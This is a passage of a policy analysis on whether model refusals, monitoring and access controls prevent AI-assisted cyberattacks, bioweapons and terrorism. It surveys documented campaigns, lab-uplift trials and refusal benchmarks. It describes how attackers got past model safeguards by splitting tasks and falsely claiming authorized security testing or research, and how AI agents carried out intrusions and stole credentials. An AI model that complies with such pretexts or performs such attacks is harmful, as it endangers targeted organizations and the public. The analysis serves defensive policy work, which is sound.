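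NCSC still expects defenders to keep an advantage, because they own the systems and can monitor them, change them and decide what counts as normal behavior. An intruder on Zero Energy had to discover how the network worked, while its owner could have known that from the start. But NCSC warns that defenders will have this advantage only if they invest in using it. Companies that write insecure software often don't bear the losses when someone breaks into it, and the British government plans to consult on making them liable. A law could change how they build the next generation of products, but it would come too late for most systems that have to withstand open-weight models in 2027.

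## What recorded attacks show about attackers' choice of models

Restricting a model or having it refuse can prevent only attacks by people who would otherwise have used that model. Investigators have recovered logs and configuration files that show which models some attackers chose and, occasionally, why they switched.

### Attacks through monitored models

In November 2025, Anthropic described the spying campaign whose organizers had connected hacking tools to its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic was highly confident that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion.

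The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the job into small tasks and telling it that it was helping a security company with a defensive test. Claude's mistakes slowed them down, since it sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, investigated for about ten days, banned the accounts as it identified them and warned the victims. Anthropic didn't say whether the group came back or moved to another model.

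Refusals failed in this case, and monitoring worked only after some of the break-ins. Monitoring did let the provider warn the victims, which no provider could have done if the group had run a downloaded model on its own machines.

Google's reports describe attackers handing more and more of their work to AI during 2026. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a shift from early trials to industrial-scale use. The September edition described an attacker who broke into an organization's cloud account and used an AI coding chatbot to build a system of agents there. According to CyberInsider, a security news site, the attacker built and launched the system in less than six hours and used it to steal thousands of other people's passwords and keys. The agents fixed their own errors and changed internet addresses without help. CyberInsider mentions no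 refusal or ban that hindered the attacker.

Google also saw a China-linked spying group try to build an agent that could explore a target by itself, but the group did not succeed.

The security company CrowdStrike found four more groups that had used AI in attacks between May and August 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarizes a WIRED article. The groups mostly used Claude, along with DeepSeek's open-weight models. All four got around the models' safeguards, often by claiming to do authorized security testing. In Erdem's experiment, the same claim met no lasting refusals. One group targeted health care in Argentina and compromised at least 15 organizations. Two of the groups showed less technical skill but still got into multiple targets.

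These groups are further evidence against Saxe's view that attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models. If they used Claude to carry out the break-ins, Anthropic's monitoring detected them too late to protect the victims.

### An attacker who settled on DeepSeek

The best evidence that attackers substitute one model for another comes from Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. It studied a Chinese-speaking attacker who had set up two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, through a proxy, which passes requests along and makes them harder to trace. The attacker used Claude Code only to check that the connection worked, but chose DeepSeek for automated attacks and ran it in Hermes Agent, an open-source agent framework.

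OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that after repeated attempts it had disabled an account it believes was linked to the campaign. Unit 42 thinks controls like these probably led the attacker to pick the most permissive model.

The automated attacks failed. In a session on May 7, 2026, the agent downloaded a published exploit for Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and searched 84 installations for the flaw. It found one vulnerable version, but the exploit needed a setting that the owner hadn't turned on. The agent then switched to n8n, a popular automation program. It checked about 40 installations and found three vulnerable versions, but the n8n exploit needed an upload form that didn't require a login, and none of the targets had one.

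The attacker did better by hand, stealing data from three organizations through a flaw in a Citrix networking product and running commands on 11 other systems. Codex may have helped. The attacker had given it full access to the folders for developing exploits but had limited its local record-keeping, so Unit 42 couldn't tell how much the attacker had used it.

It is unclear whether the refusals prevented any break-ins. They seem to have pushed the attacker toward a different model for the automated work, but that work failed because of how the targets were set up. A stronger model might have picked more promising flaws, but it also couldn't have used an upload form that the targets didn't have.

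This attacker hadn't downloaded DeepSeek either. The requests went to DeepSeek's own service, so the company could have refused them or closed the account. But DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so many other companies can offer the same models, and the attacker could easily have rented a similar one from another company.

### Artex

In August 2026, a developer called Autumn-27 published Artex, an agent framework for penetration testing, on the code-sharing site GitHub. The user connects a language model and describes a goal in ordinary words. Artex then creates agents that specialize in different hacking tasks (Cox, 2026, *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*). It works with any model, including Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Kimi.

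The FBI issued an alert on November 13 about Artex, a tool that automates cyberattacks. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that some intrusions took under three hours from choosing a target to gaining privileged access, such as an administrator's powers. According to the FBI, Artex lets people with minimal expertise run complex attacks on many targets at once. It is good at finding systems that get little attention from security staff, such as supplier portals, old services and employee apps.

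The best-known victims were South Korean banks, including Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana. The attacks exposed customers' personal and credit card data and caused some outages. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) traced the attacks to servers the attacker had left open. The files showed no specific plan to make money. The suspect may be a 26-year-old in China's Guangdong province, according to AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026).

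A more organized group used Artex in October. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) describes a campaign against more than 200 organizations by a group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda. In 11 days, the group used a single Artex controller to attack targets in at least 14 countries. CrowdStrike says the group broke deep into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and compromised an interior ministry in the Middle East. Bot Mutiny notes that no government or victim has confirmed CrowdStrike's findings.

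The FBI also found that attackers most often connected Chinese models to Artex, predominantly DeepSeek's Flash models. It attributed this to the models' balance of capabilities, low cost and "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing".

| Attack | Models | How the attacker reached them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spying campaign, 2025 | Claude | Accounts that Anthropic later banned | Broke into a few of about 30 targets |
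| Unit 42's case, spring 2026 | DeepSeek; others set up or tested | DeepSeek directly, Claude and GPT-5.4 through a proxy | Automated attacks failed, manual ones succeeded |
| CrowdStrike's four groups, May to August 2026 | Mostly Claude, some DeepSeek | Not reported | One group compromised at least 15 organizations |
| South Korean banks, 2026 | Mainly DeepSeek Flash; also GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 | DeepSeek probably through a reseller | Stole customer data |
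| Vapor Panda, October 2026 | DeepSeek | Not reported | Broke into at least three ministries |

None of these accounts identifies a restricted model such as Mythos 5 as the attacker's tool. We would expect this if the restrictions worked, but these attackers still achieved a lot without one. Many Artex users chose a cheap open-weight model over the best one, and it was good enough for poorly defended systems.

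The reasons the FBI gave for attackers choosing DeepSeek have different implications for refusal. If attackers choose it because it rarely refuses, then refusals by stronger models are steering them to a weaker one, which helps whenever the stronger model would have let them into more systems. If they choose it for its price, they would probably use it even if Claude and GPT refused nothing. The FBI didn't say which reason mattered most.

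News reports can also mislead readers about which model an attacker used. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) is one of several articles that named Claude as a tool in those attacks. The attacker did use Claude Code, but that program can run on other companies' models. *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes CrowdStrike as saying that the attacker used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 for additional Claude Code sessions. Some of the other sessions may have run on Claude, but Claude's refusals and Anthropic's monitoring of Claude were irrelevant to the sessions that ran on other models.

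On October 8, Artex's author published a statement condemning the attacks. The author also took the code off GitHub and announced that future versions would be closed, but it was too late to stop the tool from spreading. The FBI found modified versions, archived copies and a commercial edition still available, and Cox spoke to several people who were handing out copies. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers* reported that by November 12, attackers were using a variant called AntiFox to steal cloud credentials.

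*ARTEX* (Lake, 2026) reports that on November 5 the internet-scanning company Censys counted 1,465 machines with an Artex control page open to the internet. The FBI's alert a week later cited a Censys count of more than 1,600. The number of attackers could be lower, because some of these machines may belong to honest penetration testers and one attacker may run several. It could also be higher, because a careful attacker would keep the page hidden and wouldn't be counted.

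### The rise since September

On November 24, Britain's NCSC said it had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the rise largely to widely available attack frameworks combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal resellers of model access (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Artex was getting the most attention, but the agency named five other frameworks and expected the tools in use to change over time. Some attacks caused downtime and others gave the attacker a foothold in the network (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*).

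According to NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, none of the weaknesses were new, and the agents used tools that a typical attacker already had. But the agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly, learned from failures at once and were cheap to run in large numbers. In Rodriguez and colleagues' terms, this is mostly throughput uplift. The FBI put more weight on how Artex helps people with little skill, for whom it may also make new kinds of attack possible.

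NCSC judged that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The frameworks are also noisy and easy to detect, though NCSC warns that future ones may be stealthier. According to Greig's account of the FBI alert, Artex sets off alarms but moves so fast that defenders struggle to keep up.

This is good evidence for hardening, but the attackers were mostly using cheap models, so NCSC's judgment doesn't cover attackers with a model as capable as the one that beat AISI's Zero Energy network. Owners also may not prevent the next attacks, even though they could have prevented these. NCSC's David Chismon, who helped write the post, expects AI to benefit attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defenses aren't yet mature enough to rely on.

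The frameworks used open models and closed models accessed through resellers. Limits on a closed model can't affect attackers who use open ones, but the resellers exist partly because providers try to control who gets access.

### Resold and stolen access

A reseller opens or buys accounts with AI providers, sells access to them, and forwards its customers' requests through them. The provider may have checked the identity and payment details of whoever opened the account, but it has checked nothing about the customer who wrote the request.

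Reselling also makes it harder to monitor accounts over time, because the reseller can spread one attack over many accounts and mix it with other customers' requests. The provider may still notice that an account is used around the clock for unrelated projects in several languages. It can ban the reseller, but the reseller can open more accounts and the attacker can find another reseller.

Refusals still work when an attacker reaches the model through a reseller. In the case Unit 42 reported, OpenAI refused the requests even though the attacker had set up Codex through a proxy.

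Others steal access instead of buying it from a reseller. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the security researcher hrbrmstr (2026) describes an experiment with decoy servers that held fake keys to Amazon's cloud. Over six days, someone used six rented machines to steal 53 sets of keys. Within ten seconds of each theft, the thief tried the keys on the cheapest text-generating model in Amazon's AI service, perhaps to check whether they worked. To avoid being blocked, the thief's software posed as the web crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies.

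Amazon found attackers using Artex itself for this kind of theft. *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys*, from Application Security Standards, describes how they targeted applications that store keys to several AI providers. The attackers used the stolen keys to pay for the AI that searched for more keys. Amazon observed this on its own decoy servers, so the evidence shows how the attackers work but not how many real companies lost keys. In a case Google described, an attacker used a leaked GitHub credential to set up AI services and powerful computers in the victim's cloud account.

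Prices for stolen AI accounts and developers' credentials more than doubled on underground markets in 2026, according to National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, which summarizes Google's September report. Google sees growing demand. Bans and stricter identity checks could also have raised prices by making working accounts scarcer, which would mean the restrictions are having some effect. Either way, people wouldn't pay more for something they could replace equally well for free, so some attackers must still think closed models are worth paying for. Other buyers may want cheap access for ordinary work.

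Google responds by shutting down accounts, strengthening its models' defenses and automating more of its threat detection. Anthropic limits vetted organizations' software keys to seven days, which reduces what a stolen key is worth to a buyer but doesn't stop a thief who uses it ten seconds after stealing it. Access restrictions also depend on customers' own security, because a company that leaves its keys in a public file gives away access however carefully the provider vetted the company.

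### Capability and adoption

Most of the tests in earlier sections measure what a model can do. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argued that such tests are of little use for judging risk unless one also knows whether attackers will adopt the model and how much harm they could then do. They expected attackers to adopt a tool if it cuts costs, lets them hit many targets at once, takes little skill to use or helps them avoid detection.

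Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. ChatGPT could write fluent emails from November 2022, but the FBI recorded no notable rise in reported phishing attacks in 2023. Another group's count rose gradually until March 2023 and then dropped suddenly, which the group attributed to the closure of a program that gave away free web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda concluded that writing the emails probably wasn't what had limited phishing. If they are right, a model that refused to write phishing emails would have prevented few attacks, far fewer than closing the program did.

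Events since then mostly support their argument. NCSC dates the rise in attacks to September 2026, the month after the Artex framework came out, rather than to the spring, when a much stronger model was released. Artex is cheap to run, handles many targets and needs little skill. Attackers adopted it even though it isn't good at avoiding detection, presumably because a detected attack can still succeed if nobody responds in time. Cheap models also improved during 2026, so the timing doesn't prove that Artex caused the rise.

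Lukošiūtė and Swanda's own risk estimate has held up less well. They judged that chatbots assisting attackers posed only a moderate risk because the practical advantages were limited. That may have been right for a chatbot that answers questions, but the attackers who used Artex had agents do the work. Estimates based on how attackers currently use AI can go out of date as quickly as test scores.

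Criminals also use AI for fraud. The FBI's report for 2025 was the first to count complaints that mentioned AI. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* gives a total of more than 22,000, with losses of $893 million. Investment scams with confirmed use of AI accounted for $632 million, about 7% of all investment scam losses. The FBI says the true figures could be higher, since victims may not realize that AI wrote the messages.

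### What the record leaves out

The known cases are a poor sample of all AI-assisted attacks. A provider can report only on its own users. Suppose 100 attackers use a closed model and another 100 run an open-weight model on their own machines. If the provider catches 60 of its users and investigators find five of the open-weight users, 92% of the known cases involve the closed model, although only half of the attackers used it.

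Security companies can find attackers whichever model they use, but have relied heavily on the attackers' carelessness. CrowdStrike could study the four groups, the attack on South Korean banks and Vapor Panda because the attackers had left files or servers open. Unit 42 found its attacker because the AI agent had shared the attacker's whole home folder on the internet. Groups that run an open-weight model offline and protect their servers are the least likely to appear in any report, so the record probably understates how much skilled attackers use downloaded models.

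The victim usually sees only the commands that reach its network, and they may look the same whichever model produced them. People can also blame AI for incidents it didn't cause. After a series of outages at large organizations in November 2026, an FBI official said that Artex didn't appear to be connected to them, according to ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026).

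The biggest gap in records of attacks is the attacks that never happened. Someone who gives up after a refusal leaves no victim and no exposed server, so a list of successful attacks makes refusals look less effective than they are. Counting every refused request or banned account as a prevented attack makes them look more effective than they are, because the person may have switched to another model, such as DeepSeek.

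Providers have some of the missing data and could publish how many accounts stop after a refusal, how many rephrase the request until it works, and how many banned users they later recognize under a new name. To learn what someone does after leaving for another model, they would have to compare records with other providers and with people who investigate break-ins. Guru and colleagues made a start by contributing some of their results to Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches.

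## Whether the conclusions hold for biological, chemical and terrorist attacks

Protecting a whole population from a new virus takes much longer than patching a server, which its owner can do in days. Markets and train stations are hard to secure because they have to stay open to strangers. A single successful biological attack could also kill more people than any known cyberattack has.

Anderljung and Hazell thought restrictions made sense where later measures aren't enough, the potential harm is high, and the provider can target the misuse. Biological weapons meet all three conditions better than cyberattacks do. But turning a model's answer into a weapon takes a lot of physical work, so it is less clear how much the model matters.

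### Knowledge that few people need

Security professionals routinely need to know how an exploit works, but very few biologists need help obtaining a dangerous pathogen. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to sort biological questions into three tiers. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 test questions.

| Tier | Questions | Who should get an answer |
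|---|---|---|
| Highest risk, such as how to obtain live dangerous pathogens | 249 | No ordinary user |
| Dual-use research, such as general methods of virus engineering | 149 | Verified researchers |
| Related biology, including harmless questions about risky subjects | 144 | Everyone |

Anderljung and Hazell's ratio shows how much a narrow target helps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one request in a million is part of an attempt to make a biological weapon, and that each such request does 100,000 times as much harm as a legitimate request does good. The first two brackets multiply to 0.1, as in the earlier example. Anthropic's best published classifier flagged about 0.05% of ordinary traffic. If it catches 90% of the malicious requests, the third bracket is 1,800, compared with 30 in that example, and the filter does 180 times as much good as harm.

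If blocked attackers get 80% of what they wanted from another model, the result is still 36. In the earlier example, the same substitution made the filter do more harm than good. But if the other model is just as useful to them, the result is zero, no matter how accurate the filter is.

The average also hides who bears the cost, such as the virologists whose professional work Fable 5 still blocks.

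Marshall and colleagues found that some models freely give out high-risk information while others refuse harmless questions. An attacker can take each question to whichever model will answer it, so one strict provider achieves little alone. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested whether seven models could choose and run software for designing proteins and predicting how viruses change. The leading closed models often refused the risky tasks or were blocked by a filter. Most of the seven could run the software, but not reliably.

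### What AI adds in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with the physical work. From June to August 2025, the research group Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped lab. They had to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus without a teacher. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the other half had only the internet.

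Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More AI users succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), but the difference could be due to chance. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI may not have helped, or it may have more than doubled people's chances.

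As in RAND's hacking trial, people with AI got further than those without it, even when they didn't finish. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The models ran without safety classifiers, so classifiers weren't the reason AI helped so little.

Bad advice explains part of it, according to *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by RAND and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA, which takes no manual skill, and then assemble them. The original analysis found that 56 AI users had chosen correctly. Only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that most had failed at the lab bench. But the participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right pieces and a suitable method, so the success rate at the bench was up to 41% instead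 of 21%.

If all 60 AI users who ordered materials had received good advice and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been the most capable. But the reanalysis found that 2026 models no longer make these mistakes, so the trial is weak evidence of how much today's models could help.

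AI helped much more with work done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for some. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of four tests, they also beat experts working without AI. A critical commentary, *Novice Uplift?*, points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so novices with AI still got most answers wrong. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting risky information despite the models' safeguards, but those dated from mid-2025 or earlier.

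Biosecurity researchers disagree about how much attackers' lack of hands-on skill protects against misuse. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic lab skills. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. One person's success with explosives doesn't show that viruses are as easy to make. Nearly everyone in Active Site's trial failed despite having a good lab, although an attacker could spend much longer than the trial's eight weeks.

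Success in the lab also isn't the same as a successful attack. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to consider a future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

Trained scientists may be the greater concern because they already have the manual skills. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends piloting trials with experts now. In September 2026, Anthropic blocked scientists who had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*). A physician's commentary, *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), counts five cases. Such research doesn't prove that anyone intended to build a weapon.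 But Anthropic could notice and stop it only because the scientists were using a closed model.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained a version that almost never refused and was as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing power.

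They compared this version with OpenAI's closed o3, also without refusals, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse than o3 on the others. It still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in lab procedures. In separate tests by SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek with web browsing.

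On most of the biology tests, an existing open-weight model did about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was available. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that even the specially trained version stayed below the company's "High" level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. These findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

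The researchers didn't give the rival open-weight models the same extra training, so they underestimated what attackers could already do with those models. That makes the case for release stronger. But the method compares each release with the one before, so it can miss a large cumulative increase. If ten developers in turn each release a model that is 5% more capable than the last, every release looks minor, but together they raise capability by 63%.

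Developers have since used gpt-oss as part of the baseline for assessing their own models. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found that the company's new model performed at or below the level of similar open models, including gpt-oss, on chemical and biological tests. That supports releasing Meta's model, but it is little evidence about whether much stronger models would be safe to release.

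The strongest models have improved a lot since then. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers consider relevant to real risks. Marshall and colleagues note that OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" in biology, and that Anthropic added strong safeguards to Opus 4.8 because it could plausibly help people with basic technical training. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, has since matched the general ability of a Claude model from September 2026, so it may already have the biological abilities that led these companies to add safeguards. This is uncertain because the British and American government tests of Kimi covered hacking, not biology.

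OpenAI also tried to limit gpt-oss's ability in biology by removing about half of certain biological material from its training data. The model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. The removal left most of that ability intact, as did Moonshot's removal of hacking material.

### What models tell would-be terrorists

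In a pilot, Tech Against Terrorism, an organization that works against terrorists' use of technology, tested how 27 models respond to requests for help with an attack. Its director, Adam Hadley, described the pilot in the July 2026 issue of the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel. The requests covered 26 kinds of misuse, including weapons, planning and avoiding detection. One version of each request stated a wish to cause harm, one gave no purpose, and one claimed to come from a researcher.

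Graders sorted nearly 2,500 answers by whether the model refused, helped, or warned the user and then helped. They judged that around a third of the answers gave more than a competent person could find through web searches in about the same time.

| Result | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Full refusals | 57% |
| A warning followed by the requested help | 15% |
| Refusals of questions about explosives | about 80% |
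| Help with planning, avoiding detection and autonomous operations | about two-thirds |
| Help when the user stated a harmful purpose | 17% |
| Help when the user claimed to be a researcher | 42% |

Claiming to be a researcher made the models much more helpful, whereas claims of authorization made models less helpful in the data that Campbell and colleagues studied.

Claude, a closed model, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, were the safest. MiniMax, an open-weight model from China, came close. Hadley concluded that whether a model was open or closed wasn't what mattered most, but only four of the 27 models were closed, too few for a general comparison.

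Two of the open-weight models were modified versions without safety training, and they helped with 89% and 100% of requests. Falcon3's good result therefore applies only to the version its developer released. If all the models answered the same number of prompts, the two modified models raised the overall rate of help by about four or five points.

Hadley calls the results a lower bound because the testers asked each question only once and didn't try to get around refusals. That is a reasonable description of how often models help, but an answer that is more useful than a web search may still not make an attack possible. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which people used AI for operational help, linked to more than 70 deaths. Those figures don't show how many of the attacks would have failed without AI.

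Other specialists expect AI to change terrorism less. In the May 2026 issue of CTC Sentinel, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin argued that terrorists prefer cheap, reliable and simple tools, and that many of the feared uses of AI remain hypothetical. The CSIS report *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* describes the likely effect as "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Hadley replies that a modified model on a private computer is also cheap and simple, and that no provider can monitor it.

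The case for refusal is weaker for attacks with knives, vehicles or guns than for biological weapons, because attackers need little specialized knowledge. Refusals may still keep an isolated person from getting encouragement and help with planning. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to take conventional attacks about as seriously as chemical and biological ones, and to hire terrorism experts.

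### Developers, distributors and governments

In October 2026, the Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Casper, Kamachee and colleagues. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has gone wrong and consider what could have caused it. This one examines how mistakes by AI developers, and also by distributors and governments, could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. It includes two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions that later events could prove wrong.

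Hadley's article gives examples of the choices each group faces, such as a developer publishing a model's weights without testing how easily others can remove its safeguards. Hadley knew of no major open-weight release with such a published test, but OpenAI's gpt-oss study appears to include one, since it reported that refusals fell to nearly zero. OpenAI still released the model, basing its decision on the model's capabilities rather than on whether the safeguards would last.

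Distributors include the websites that offer models for download and the companies that run them for customers. Mainstream sites carried the two modified models in the pilot. Hadley suggests that companies hosting such models at scale should check their customers, which would restore some of the oversight that a developer loses by publishing weights. Such checks wouldn't affect anyone who runs a model privately.

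The US government's testing agreements with AI companies cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, but Hadley found no plans to systematically measure how models respond to requests for help with terrorism. Governments can order a company to withdraw a closed model, as happened with Fable 5, but not one whose weights are public.

### Defenses outside the model

Some defenses work whichever model an attacker uses, as hardening does against cyberattacks.

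| Defense | What it does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesis screening | Companies that make DNA to order check the sequence and the customer | Some companies may not check |
| Controls on materials | Rules limit who may buy or keep dangerous pathogens, toxins and chemicals | Many chemicals and much equipment have ordinary uses |
| Disease surveillance | Hospitals and laboratories look for unusual outbreaks | It starts working only after people are infected |
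| Vaccines and treatments | They prevent illness or make it less severe | Developing, producing and distributing them takes time |
| Protection of public places | Barriers and guards make attacks harder | The attacker can choose another place |

One advantage of screening over patching is that a single DNA company can check all its customers' orders. Gounder sees gaps in US screening and in the federal rules for risky research. Closing these gaps would help even against someone with an unrestricted model.

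Refusals can support the screening of DNA orders. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested how well AI agents could help evade this screening, design DNA fragments and operate laboratory robots. It recommends limiting help with evasion for everyone and offering the other two abilities through tiered access. The case for refusing to help with evasion is strong, because hardly any legitimate user needs that help.

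Controls on materials matter especially for chemical weapons and explosives. These don't spread from person to person as a virus can, so an attacker has to obtain enough material to cause all of the harm. A better model can't supply that material, though it might suggest alternatives that the rules don't cover.

Disease surveillance can't prevent an attack, but it can greatly reduce the damage. If cases double every five days, detecting an outbreak 15 days earlier means detecting it at one-eighth the size. Vaccines take longer to help. Even the first COVID-19 vaccines, which were developed exceptionally fast, received authorization about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome.

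Defenders can therefore do less with the lead time here than in cybersecurity. Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws in a month, but even those vaccines took longer to develop than the roughly five months by which Kimi trailed Mythos 5 in hacking. If biology has a similar lag, defenders can take some useful steps, such as getting more companies to screen orders, but they can't finish protecting the public. Restriction still prevents some attacks while it lasts, and a delay of a few months may matter a lot when one attack could kill millions. When an open-weight model catches up, the protection ends as it does in cybersecurity, but with the public less prepared.

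How well restrictions work depends on the attacker. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarizes a policy analysis that proposes nine layers of defense. According to this summary, cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but other countries mostly have to deter a state program. A state can employ its own biologists and run its own laboratories, so a refusal from a chatbot or a DNA company would not stop it. A lone attacker with an unrestricted open-weight model would still need materials and a place to work. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, notes that scientists have already used AI to produce new viruses, and calls for layered defenses before anyone shows that AI-enabled biological weapons work.
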